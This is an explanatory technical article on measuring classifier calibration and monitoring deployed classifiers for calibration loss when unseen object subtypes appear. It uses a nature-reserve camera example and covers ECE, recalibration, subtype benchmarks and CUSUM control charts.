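# Monitoring Deployed Classifiers for Loss of Calibration When New Object Subtypes Appear

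## Calibration, recalibration and object subtypes

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, and most classifiers attach to each decision a number that looks like a probability. A classifier is calibrated if these numbers match how often its decisions are correct, so that 80% of the decisions given 0.8 are correct. Engineers can measure calibration, and often repair it, before a classifier goes into use. Maintaining it is harder, because later cases may include kinds of object that the classifier's builders had no examples of. Monitoring means comparing predictions with outcomes during use to detect a loss of calibration.

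The running example comes from *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026). Cameras photograph a nature reserve, and the wardens want to detect illicit vehicles of any type. For each image, a neural network outputs a raw number between 0 and 1, called the confidence score, with higher values favouring "vehicle" over "animal". The network's last step is commonly a softmax, which exponentiates the unbounded output for each class and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities must, but this calculation does not ensure that 80% of images with a score of 0.8 show vehicles.

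### Measuring calibration

Checking whether a classifier is calibrated takes many images. The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast was between 40 and 49%. A reliability diagram plots a point for each group, or bin, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The point for the 40–49% bin lies a little above it, so those forecasts were too low.

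The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average gap between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. Suppose the reserve's cameras take 100 images. The classifier gives 60 of them a vehicle probability of 0.1, and 9 of those (15%) show vehicles. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.9, and 30 of those (75%) show vehicles. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

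The version in widest use, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularised, compares confidence with accuracy instead. Confidence here means the probability of whichever class the classifier picks, so a vehicle probability of 0.1 counts as a confidence of 0.9 in "animal". With $B_m$ the $m$-th of $M$ bins of confidence and $n$ the number of cases,

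$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

On the 100 images this also comes to 0.09, since 81 answers are right at a confidence of 0.9. The two versions can differ, though. Suppose 100 images are given a vehicle probability of 0.1 and 15 of them show vehicles, while another 100 are given 0.9 and 95 of them do. Every vehicle probability is too low by 0.05, yet the confidence version is zero, because too much confidence in "animal" cancels too little confidence in "vehicle". From here on, ECE means the confidence version unless stated otherwise. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence falls below it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the same model can be both, at different levels of confidence.

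Binning can also distort the estimate of calibration error. Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes, and chance fluctuations push the estimate above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, according to *V-ECE* (2026). Abandoning bins does not fully solve the problem, because *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that no estimator of the squared error is reliable on finite samples without assumptions. On a few hundred images, the difference between an ECE of 0.02 and one of 0.01 deserves little weight.

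ECE also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are informative. Vehicles appear in 39 of the first 100 images, so a classifier that gave every image a probability of 0.39 would have an ECE of zero but be useless to the wardens. The Brier score reflects both calibration and informativeness. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a vehicle and 0 for an animal. A probability of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the image shows a vehicle and 0.81 if it shows an animal. Lower scores are better, and the original classifier scores 0.162, compared with 0.238 for the constant forecast.

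*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023) gives the standard decomposition of the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating the cases, plus the variability of the outcomes. For the 100 images, this is 0.0105 − 0.0864 + 0.2379 = 0.1620. Perfect recalibration would remove only the first term, leaving a score of about 0.15. A rising Brier score may therefore mean that the images have become harder, even though calibration has not changed.

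### Right order, wrong probabilities

Accuracy is separate from calibration. Two classifiers can rank the reserve's images in the same order and label them the same way, each with 85% accuracy, while the first has an average confidence of 0.85 and the second 0.99. The second is miscalibrated because its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. Both still have the same AUC, which is the chance that a randomly drawn vehicle image scores higher than a randomly drawn animal image. As Guthrie and Franck observe, no transformation that preserves the order of the predictions can change the AUC.

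More accurate networks have not reliably been better calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.9% for an old five-layer network and 16.5% for a more accurate 110-layer network, whose confidence was well above its accuracy. Newer networks are often underconfident on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that ConvNeXt, which classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, was underconfident and had an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 3.8% for an older Vision Transformer that classified 81.8% correctly.

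The same fault occurs in the field. *DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies animals in camera footage from African forests, and reports an ECE of 0.17 on videos from Uganda, with accuracy above confidence in most bins. Determining whether a given classifier is overconfident or underconfident requires labelled data.

### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects a classifier's output without changing the classifier itself. An analyst sets aside labelled images not used in training, because scores on training images are misleadingly good, and uses them to fit a function that turns each confidence score into a recalibrated probability. The simplest common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's outputs by a single number $T$ before the softmax. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Temperature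 scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

The linear log-odds (LLO) function has two parameters:

$$g(x) = \frac{\delta x^{\gamma}}{\delta x^{\gamma} + (1-x)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \delta > 0.$$

It is easiest to read in terms of odds. A probability of 0.8 has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and its log-odds are the logarithm of 4. On that scale the function is a straight line:

$$\log\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)} = \gamma \log\frac{x}{1-x} + \log\delta.$$

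The parameter $\delta$ moves every probability in the same direction. With $\delta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, all odds double, so 0.5 becomes 0.67 and 0.8 becomes 0.89. The shift on the log-odds scale is $\log\delta$, not $\delta$, as Guthrie and Franck (2024) note in *BRcal*. The parameter $\gamma$ spreads the probabilities out or draws them together. With $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, 0.8 becomes 0.94 and 0.2 becomes 0.06. With $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, they become 0.67 and 0.33. In both cases, 0.5 stays the same. When both parameters equal 1, the probabilities do not change. For two classes, temperature scaling is the special case $\delta = 1$, $\gamma = 1/T$.

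Fitting means searching for the $\delta$ and $\gamma$ that make the observed outcomes most probable, a computation about as heavy as logistic regression. Franck and colleagues did this for a network that they had trained to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images. On the 10,000 test images they obtained $\delta = 0.89$ and $\gamma = 0.17$. A $\gamma$ so far below 1 means that the raw scores were much too extreme. With these values the function converts scores as follows:

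| Confidence score | Recalibrated probability of a vehicle |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.999 | 0.74 |
| 0.999999 | 0.90 |

The difference matters when someone acts on the number. Suppose that missing a vehicle is four times as bad for the reserve as sending a ranger out for nothing. With calibrated probabilities, Silva Filho and colleagues' decision rule is to send the ranger whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Wardens who applied that threshold to the raw scores would ignore every image scoring between about 0.0006 and 0.2, even though the fitted curve gives those images a 20 to 41% chance of containing a vehicle.

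All of this holds for images like those used to fit the recalibration. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution. When Hekler and colleagues severely distorted the test images, one network, EVA, had a larger ECE with temperature scaling than without it.

### Subtypes, old and new

The classifier has to predict one of two coarse classes, vehicle or animal, and each contains subtypes. In CIFAR-10 the vehicles are airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and the animals are birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses. The wardens never ask for the subtype, but the network learns what a vehicle looks like only from the subtypes in its training images. A new subtype belongs to one of the coarse classes but is absent from both the training data and the recalibration data. If the only vehicles in both datasets are cars, ships and trucks, a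 light aircraft over the reserve belongs to a new subtype of vehicle.

Franck and colleagues argue that the realistic case is a subtype absent from both the training and recalibration sets, because an analyst who knew of it during training would include it in recalibration, and one who discovered it during recalibration would not put the classifier into use. Researchers reproduce this situation by holding subtypes back. *BREEDS* (2020) introduced benchmarks made from ImageNet in which the test images belong to familiar classes but to subpopulations missing from training. The change barely affects people who attempt the same task. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) used splits of this kind in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* and measured an ECE 5 to 28 percentage points higher on new subtypes than on known ones.

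Three other changes are easy to confuse with a new subtype. One is an object of no known class, such as a tent in front of the camera. "Vehicle" and "animal" are both wrong, so the classifier should reject the image. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) surveys methods that aim to do this. The light aircraft does have a correct class, so the prediction for its image can be checked against that class.

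Whether an object belongs to a new class or is a new subtype of a known class depends on what the classifier is meant to distinguish. The predecessor of the forest system had 35 classes, none of them for goats. Magaldi and colleagues tested it as an alarm for crop-raiding primates at the edge of a Ugandan park, and 11 of 50 goat passages set it off. Those goats belonged to no known class for a classifier that names species, but they would have been a new subtype of animal for one that only separates animals from vehicles.

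Image corruption, such as that caused by fog or a dirty lens, changes an image's appearance but not its content, as defined in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats night-time similarly, as a change in conditions while the categories stay familiar. A new subtype, however, can appear in a sharp, well-lit photograph. Su and colleagues point out that it falls between the usual headings because its correct label is familiar, as with corruption, but the content of the image has changed.

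Finally, the mix of known subtypes can change. Suppose that of 100 images given 0.8, 80 show trucks and 20 show deer. In a season with three times as many deer, the same classifier would give 0.8 to 80 trucks and 60 deer, and only 57% of those images would show vehicles. The classifier would no longer be calibrated, even though it scores each truck and each deer as before. If all animals became three times as common, the right correction would be an LLO shift with $\delta = 1/3$. An analyst can work that out by reweighting old labelled images, but a new subtype has no old images to reweight.

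### The monitoring problem

Once the cameras are running, the wardens receive a recalibrated probability for each image immediately, but they learn its true label later, if at all. Franck and colleagues mention other settings with the same lag. Factory staff learn at a downstream inspection whether a part was faulty, and hospital staff learn after an operation whether the patient survived. In the reserve, someone has to look at a photograph to determine its true label, and the wardens use a classifier because they don't have time to look at every photograph.

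A monitor compares whatever outcomes arrive with the predicted probabilities and raises an alarm when the disagreement passes some limit. It can raise a false alarm while calibration still holds, or take too long to raise one after calibration has failed. The number of cases between the change and the alarm is the detection delay. A crude monitor illustrates the tradeoff between false alarms and delay. It groups images given a 0.8 probability of showing a vehicle into batches of ten, and raises an alarm when five or fewer in a batch show one. If the probabilities are right, 3.3% of batches trigger an alarm by chance, or about one false alarm every 305 images. If the true frequency has dropped to 50%, the alarm comes after 16 images on average. Lowering the limit from five to three reduces false alarms to about one every 11,600 images, but increases the average delay to 58 images.

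Run lengths vary widely around averages like these. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 200 at each time point, the average run length (the mean number of time points until an alarm) is 200, but half of all false alarms come within the first 138 time points and a tenth within the first 21.

Moving the limit reduces one error but increases the other. A better statistic can reduce both, and the chart that Franck and colleagues propose raised its alarm at the 33rd image after birds and planes first entered their version of the reserve. That count requires every image to be labelled. If the wardens check a random tenth of the photographs, a delay of 58 labelled images becomes about 580 images taken, plus any that arrive while the labels are pending.

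## Why a new subtype breaks calibration

Calibration is a property of a whole stream of cases, so new arrivals can break it even while the classifier treats every familiar case as before. Suppose the wardens have recalibrated their classifier, and among images of known subtypes with a vehicle probability of $p$, a fraction $p$ show vehicles. Images of new subtypes then start to arrive. Of all the images that now receive the probability $p$, let $w(p)$ be the share that belong to new subtypes, and let $r_U(p)$ be the fraction of those new images that show vehicles (U stands for "unseen"). The overall event rate is the average of the two groups, weighted by their shares:

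$$\bigl(1-w(p)\bigr)\,p + w(p)\,r_U(p) \;=\; p + w(p)\,\bigl(r_U(p)-p\bigr).$$

For example, a classifier might assign a vehicle probability of 0.9 to 1,000 images of known subtypes, 900 of which show vehicles. It then assigns 0.9 to 250 images of new subtypes, 100 of planes, which count as vehicles, and 150 of birds, which don't. Now 1,000 of the 1,250 images show vehicles, so the event rate has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80. The formula gives the same result with $w = 0.2$ and $r_U = 0.4$, since 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.9) = 0.80.

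### When a new subtype does no harm

The loss is the product of two factors, and either can be small. If only one in fifty of the images scored 0.9 came from these new subtypes, the event rate would be 0.89, and the wardens would need thousands of labels to tell that from 0.90. If $r_U(p) = p$, the loss is zero, as it would be if the 250 new images were 225 planes and 25 birds. Planes alone would raise the event rate, because every plane is a vehicle, and birds alone would lower it, but in this ratio the two effects cancel. If the birds then migrate, the ratio changes and the event rate at 0.9 rises to 0.92.

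Known subtypes such as trucks and deer depend on the same kind of balance. A single new subtype is easier to judge by the classifier's confidence in whichever class it picks. The formula is the same, with confidence replacing $p$ and accuracy replacing the event rate. Planes that the classifier labels with a confidence of 0.9 don't harm calibration if it labels 90% of them correctly. If it labels only 40% of them correctly, and planes make up a fifth of the decisions at that confidence, accuracy across those decisions falls to 0.80.

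If the classifier is perfectly calibrated on known subtypes, the ECE of the whole stream is the ECE on new subtypes times their share of the stream. This is because the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is the gap for new images times their share of the bin, and the ECE weights each bin by its number of images. For example, if the ECE on new subtypes is 20 percentage points and one image in ten belongs to them, the ECE of the whole stream is 2 points.

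We cannot detect any of this with held-out images of known subtypes, because $w(p) = 0$ among them and the event rate is $p$ whatever the value of $r_U(p)$. Two classifiers could have identical reliability diagrams on a million such images even if one labels 90% of planes correctly and the other 40%. Collecting more images of cars, ships and trucks would make the recalibration more precise for those subtypes but would not reduce the uncertainty about planes.

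### Known subtypes in new proportions

When only the mix of known subtypes changes, as in the season with more deer, a similar formula gives the correction. Let $\pi_k$ be subtype $k$'s share of the stream, and $f_k(p)$ the fraction of its images that receive the probability $p$. The event rate at $p$ is then

$$\frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{vehicles}} \pi_k f_k(p)}{\sum_{k} \pi_k f_k(p)}.$$

The analyst can estimate every $f_k(p)$ from old images labelled by subtype, and then needs only the new shares $\pi_k$. When planes appear, the sums gain a term whose $f_k(p)$ nobody has measured.

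Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, turn this idea into a method. Conformal prediction gives each image a set of possible classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. That guarantee can fail when a difficult subpopulation becomes more common. Their method trains a second classifier to estimate which subpopulation an image comes from, and weights the labelled data accordingly. They prove that this restores the guarantee for any mixture of subpopulations, provided that the second classifier's estimates are good enough. The proof assumes that every deployed image comes from a subpopulation with labelled data. A plane does not, so the second classifier would have to divide its probability among cars, ships and trucks, and the correction would be suited to those instead.

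Wang and colleagues also have a version that needs no subpopulation labels and gives more weight to labelled images that resemble the new image. It has the same difficulty with planes.

### Measuring the loss

The only way to measure $r_U$ before deployment is to withhold some of the subtypes one already has. The standard design comes from *BREEDS*, by Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry. They grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones, combining several breeds into "dog", for example, and then randomly assigned the subtypes of each broad class to training or testing. The task stays the same and all the photographs come from one collection, so the main difference between the two sets is their subtypes. ImageNet's own class hierarchy groups words by meaning ("umbrella" and "roof" are both "coverings"), so they rearranged it by hand to group objects that look alike.

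Most of the networks tested in *BREEDS* lost more than 30% of their accuracy on the withheld subtypes. In two-class versions of the tasks, which are closer to the reserve's problem, the best network did better than human annotators on known subtypes but worse on new ones. Retraining only the network's last layer on images of the new subtypes recovered part of the loss, so the earlier layers had already learned features useful for subtypes absent from their training data. *BREEDS* reports accuracy but not calibration.

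Su and colleagues added the calibration measurements in August 2026. They used Living-17 and Nonliving-26 from BREEDS, ImageNet-25, an iNaturalist task, and CIFAR-100 as a small check. ImageNet-25 uses an older split by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, with new subtypes from the full ImageNet collection. In the iNaturalist task, the coarse classes are biological orders and the subtypes are species. On each dataset, they trained networks from random starting weights to predict the coarse class, using only images of known subtypes. They used separate images of the same subtypes to choose the best version of each network and to fit any recalibration.

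They compared five architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to a Vision Transformer and a ConvNeXt, but used only the two smallest on CIFAR-100, for a total of 22 combinations of network and dataset. The table shows results for ResNet-50, a widely used medium-sized network, except for CIFAR-100, where it shows the smaller ResNet-18. The first number in each pair is for known subtypes and the second is for new ones.

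| Dataset | Coarse classes | Subtypes (known / new) | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 25 | 383 / 3,872 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 34 / 34 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 52 / 52 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 25 | 3,427 / 3,427 | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |
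| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 60 / 40 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 6.2 → 33.8 |

Across all 22 combinations, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist and by 29 to 40 points on the other datasets, while mean confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. ECE ranged from 2 to 22 points on known subtypes and from 9 to 46 points on new ones.

On new subtypes, the ECE was almost equal to mean confidence minus accuracy. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, that difference is 82.3 − 60.7 = 21.6 points, and the ECE is 21.7. If the network had been underconfident in some bins and overconfident in others, the ECE would have been clearly larger than the difference. So $r_U$ in the mixture formula was below the stated confidence nearly everywhere.

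The result does not depend on the choice of bins, since using bins with equal numbers of images changed the gap between new and known subtypes by at most 0.7 points. The Brier score also rose in all 22 combinations, though the loss of accuracy alone would have raised it. Each figure comes from a single training run, although a second set of runs gave very similar gaps. Some errors on ImageNet-25 may not be caused by the network, because the check against human annotators covered only the BREEDS tasks and not the thousands of rarer categories that ImageNet-25 draws on.

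These figures describe streams made up entirely of new subtypes. If one image in ten belonged to a new subtype, ResNet-50's ECE on ImageNet-25 would be at most 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 21.7 = 4.4 points. New subtypes would be overrepresented among the less confident decisions. On this dataset, 80% of the decisions on known subtypes had a confidence above 0.93, compared with 50% of those on new subtypes, so new subtypes would make up 6.5% of the decisions above 0.93 and 22% of those below.

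Confidence also became a worse guide to which decisions were right. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, the chance that a randomly drawn correct decision had higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one fell from 0.93 on known subtypes to 0.78 on new ones. On iNaturalist, it fell from 0.90 to 0.85. Recalibration cannot fix this if it keeps the decisions in the same order of confidence. If users accept only the classifier's confident decisions and pass the other images to a person, more of the decisions they accept will be wrong.

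### New subtypes compared with damaged images

Networks are often overconfident on blurred or noisy images too, so calibration might worsen whenever accuracy falls. Su and colleagues tested this by corrupting their own test images of known subtypes in 15 ways, each at five strengths. For each kind of corruption, they interpolated to find the strength at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on new subtypes. They then compared the drop in confidence on the corrupted images with the drop on new subtypes.

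At the same loss of accuracy, corruption lowered mean confidence by 17.3 points and new subtypes lowered it by 9.9, averaged over four datasets. Corruption lowered confidence more on every dataset. The difference was largest on Living-17 (19.0 points against 8.9) and smallest on iNaturalist (8.3 against 3.8), where the comparison uses only three kinds of corruption because the others reduced accuracy too much even at their weakest.

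Corruption also broke calibration, but less severely. On ImageNet-25 it lowered accuracy by about 30 points and confidence by 18.6, so the gap between them widened by roughly 12 points, compared with roughly 19 for new subtypes. Fog over the reserve would lower average confidence noticeably, while a new kind of vehicle would lower it less. Scores designed to flag unfamiliar images also detect new subtypes only weakly.

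A likely reason is that these networks learned from coarse labels alone. That training doesn't reward a network for distinguishing trucks from cars, so it can map all vehicles to similar internal features. The network then gives a confident answer, right or wrong, for an unfamiliar object that shares some of those features. Blur and noise, by contrast, weaken the features themselves.

### What recalibration on known subtypes achieves

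The same team fitted temperature scaling on held-out images of known subtypes and applied it to both groups. For ResNet-50, the ECE changed as follows, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Known subtypes | New subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 2.5 → 1.4 | 21.7 → 17.8 |
| Living-17 | 4.5 → 2.2 | 27.6 → 19.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 4.4 → 1.6 | 26.5 → 18.7 |
| iNaturalist | 10.3 → 1.4 | 19.3 → 8.3 |

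After recalibration, the network's ECE on known subtypes was 1.4 points in both ImageNet-25 and iNaturalist. On new subtypes, it was 17.8 points in one dataset and 8.3 in the other. An analyst with only the held-out results could not have told the two situations apart.

Most of the large improvement on iNaturalist had little to do with new subtypes. The network was already overconfident on known species, and the fitted temperature of 1.65 lowered its confidence on everything. ECE fell by 8.9 points on known species and by 11.0 on new ones. On ImageNet-25, where the network was already nearly calibrated on known subtypes, the fitted temperature was only 1.2 and calibration on new subtypes improved little.

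Vector scaling, a more flexible correction that fits a separate scale and offset for each class, did slightly better than temperature scaling on ImageNet-25's new subtypes (an ECE of 16.6 points) but worse on the other three datasets. On Living-17 it left an ECE of 25.3 points, compared with 19.6 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling reduced the difference in ECE between new and known subtypes for all 20 combinations of network and dataset that Su and colleagues tried, but left between 3.3 and 19.4 points of it. A temperature fitted on labelled images of the new subtypes does much better, but nobody has such images before deployment.

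Recalibration can allow for new subtypes without using images of them. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on two BREEDS tasks and under other kinds of change, such as new hospital scanners. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the recalibration data, about one for every ten original images, and labelled each one with equal probabilities for all classes. Temperature scaling can fit these labels only by raising the temperature, which lowers confidence on every image.

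On all eight datasets that Roschewitz and colleagues tested, recalibrating single networks with textures gave the best calibration on changed data, and the kind of recalibration function made no significant difference once textures were included. On several datasets, including both BREEDS tasks, adding textures worsened calibration on familiar images. This follows from the mixture formula. Lowering every confidence brings the stated values nearer to $r_U$ but moves them away from the correct values for known subtypes, so it improves overall calibration only if enough of the stream is new. Averaging the predictions of several networks improved calibration by itself, and adding textures then often made it worse.

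### Which classes suffer most

Results for individual coarse classes vary widely around these averages. On ImageNet-25, ResNet-50's accuracy on dogs fell only from 98.7% for known subtypes to 96.0% for new ones, and its ECE rose from 1.4 to 2.2 points. Its accuracy on big cats fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, and its ECE rose from 2.1 to 80.6 points. The training data contained 117 subtypes of dog and 3 of big cat.

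Across the 25 classes, Su and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.82 between the number of known subtypes in a class and the network's overconfidence on new ones. (A correlation of −1 would mean that classes with more known subtypes were always less overconfident.) Accuracy on known subtypes did not help predict overconfidence once they accounted for the number of subtypes. So the network can do well on a class's known subtypes in testing and still fail badly on new ones, as it did with the big cats.

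The number of known subtypes is only a rough guide to a class's calibration on new ones. Vegetables, with 11 known subtypes, had an ECE of 27.5 points on new ones, while amphibians, with 8, had 9.8. The big cats may be an extreme case because the dataset has a separate "cat" class that they could easily be mistaken for. Su and colleagues still found the count useful for sorting classes into groups. When they kept only the half of the classes with more known subtypes, average overconfidence fell from 21.6 to 10.2 points.

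Classes with many subtypes also tend to have many images, and the correlation cannot separate the two effects. To isolate the effect of subtypes, the team trained ResNet-50 with one to four known subtypes per class while keeping the number of images per class fixed. As the number of known subtypes increased, the difference in ECE between new and known subtypes shrank from 31 points to 23. Some of that came from slightly worse calibration on the known subtypes, but the ECE on new subtypes also fell, from 32.5 to 25.8 points.

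Accuracy and calibration did not improve at the same rate. Going from one subtype to two raised accuracy on new subtypes from 26% to 36%, but their ECE barely changed (32.5 to 32.2 points), so confidence must have risen along with accuracy. The experiment stops at four subtypes, but the mild losses on iNaturalist, which has an average of 137 known species per order, suggest that the benefit continues well beyond four. However, iNaturalist differs from the other datasets in many ways.

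By this measure, the reserve's classifier is at risk. With planes and birds withheld, as in Franck and colleagues' study, it was trained on three subtypes of vehicle and five of animal. However, a choice between two very different classes leaves fewer ways to go wrong than a choice among 25.

A newer architecture does not by itself protect against loss of calibration. On ImageNet-25 and Living-17, the Vision Transformer had the largest loss of calibration of the five networks. It was also the least accurate on Living-17. Vision Transformers usually need more training data than these experiments used.

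### Pretrained networks

Most networks in use today start from a model someone else trained on a large general dataset. Su and colleagues tested one such case by taking a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 fine-grained classes, freezing it, and training only a final layer to predict the 25 coarse classes. The new subtypes were outside those 1,000 classes. The difference in ECE between new and known subtypes was 12.8 points, compared with 19.2 for the network trained from scratch.

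With the pretrained network, accuracy still fell by 28 points, but confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2, which accounts for the improvement. The gap between new subtypes and corrupted images also nearly disappeared. For each point of accuracy lost, the network lost 0.52 points of confidence on new subtypes and 0.56 on corrupted images. This fits the explanation above, since a network that has learned to tell 1,000 fine classes apart has not merged all the subtypes of a coarse class.

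Larger pretrained models do better still. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers from several such models, including CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. These classifiers were considerably better calibrated on changed data than networks trained from scratch, and a comparison of model sizes suggested that pretraining was the cause. Recalibrating them with textures still helped. However, a subtype that is missing from the fine-tuning data may not be new to the model. CLIP's training images came from the web and almost certainly include planes, for example.

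CLIP can also classify without fine-tuning, by comparing an image with the class names written as text. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested this on photographs of car models and found CLIP almost perfectly calibrated on all classes. After a common form of tuning on a few examples from half of the classes, CLIP stayed calibrated on those classes but became overconfident on the others. A different tuning method avoided this overconfidence but made the model underconfident on the classes used for tuning.

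More recent methods nearly avoid the tradeoff. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of about 2 points on both old and new classes, over four altered versions of ImageNet. But in these experiments, the user supplies the name of each new class. The reserve's problem is harder in that respect, because nobody gives its classifier any information about planes.

### Fakes and attacks

Outside ordinary object recognition, the clearest cases come from detectors, where known examples define one coarse class and the other is roughly everything else. In a detector of AI-generated images, the classes are "real" and "fake", and each image generator produces a subtype of fake. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) examined CNNSpot, a popular detector trained on images from one generator, ProGAN. CNNSpot tended to classify images from newer generators,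 such as Midjourney, as real. The proposed explanation is that it relies on traces of known generators and classifies any image without them as real, which makes the direction of the error predictable.

Network security has the same structure, with "attack" and "benign" as coarse classes and attack families as subtypes. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested four detectors on tabular network traffic data, such as packet sizes and timings. With thresholds set so that 1% of benign traffic raised an alarm, all four detected at least 99.9% of attacks from known families. When an entire family was missing from training, the average detection rate was 76% for a random forest and 40% for XGBoost, both of which use decision trees, and 26% and 23% for two neural networks.

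The same detectors still caught at least 90.9% of known attacks that had been altered to evade them. Altered versions of familiar cases were therefore a poor substitute for new subtypes, as they were with images. Zaro measured detection, not calibration, so the study supports only the claim that new subtypes can be far harder than known ones for models of tabular data too.

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, directly measured the probabilities that detectors gave to new families of web attack. They withheld each of seven attack families from training, recalibration and the choice of thresholds, so each met the definition of a new subtype. One detector was ModernBERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on the other families. When they withheld path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the website's own folder, ModernBERT gave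 between 37% and 60% of these attacks a probability of being an attack below 0.05 over ten training runs. Other recalibration functions did not fix this. The fine-tuned language models ranked new families above benign traffic more reliably than a simple model based on short strings of characters, but were no better calibrated on those families.

Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, rarely made such confident errors. Both return a probability for a yes-or-no question without training on the operator's traffic. But their developers have not disclosed the training data, and these attack families are public, so Kisielewicz and colleagues could not rule out that the training data included them.

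Such failures can be serious and still barely change a calibration measure. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 requests an attack probability of 0.01, and 100 of them are attacks, so it is calibrated. Then 50 attacks from a new family arrive and also receive 0.01. For these, $r_U = 1$ and the gap is as large as possible. But they make up only about 0.5% of requests, so the event rate rises from 1% to about 1.5%. ECE rises by only about half a percentage point, even though the detector missed all 50 new attacks.

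## The calibration CUSUM chart, step by step

The crude monitor described earlier tests each batch of ten images separately. If six of the ten images given a vehicle probability of 0.8 show vehicles, the result is poor but not poor enough to trigger an alarm, even if the next three batches are just as poor. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up such evidence across batches. Franck and colleagues designed one for calibration, which they first posted in October 2025 and revised in July 2026.

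Their chart needs a predicted probability and a true outcome for each case it includes. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, so the wardens could use it on a commercial product that only returns probabilities. Some earlier monitors track the fitted model's parameters, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands or more.

### Page's running total

E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM in 1954 for factory inspection. Each inspected item receives a score, which is positive if the item is evidence that quality has changed and negative if it is evidence that quality hasn't changed. The inspector adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a control limit.

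The wardens could do the same with images that the classifier gives a vehicle probability of 0.8, adding 2 for each animal and subtracting 1 for each vehicle. While the probabilities are right, the average score is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so the total stays near zero. If only half the images show vehicles, the average score is +0.5 and the total climbs. The table compares this method with the batches of ten.

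| Monitor | Images per false alarm | Images until the alarm, if the true frequency is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Batches, alarm at five or fewer vehicles | 305 | 16 |
| Running total, alarm at 9 | 417 | 16 |
| Batches, alarm at three or fewer vehicles | 11,600 | 58 |
| Running total, alarm at 17 | 15,700 | 32 |

The running total's advantage over batches of ten is larger when false alarms must be rare. A batch then needs an extreme result to trigger an alarm, while the total can reach a high limit through many mildly bad results.

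Without the reset, 1,000 images with correct probabilities would bring the total to about −400. After a change, the total would then need about 800 images just to return to zero. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives another way to understand the reset. Nobody knows when the change happened, so one could add up the scores from every possible starting point and keep the largest sum. The total with resets equals that largest sum, and updating it takes only one addition per image.

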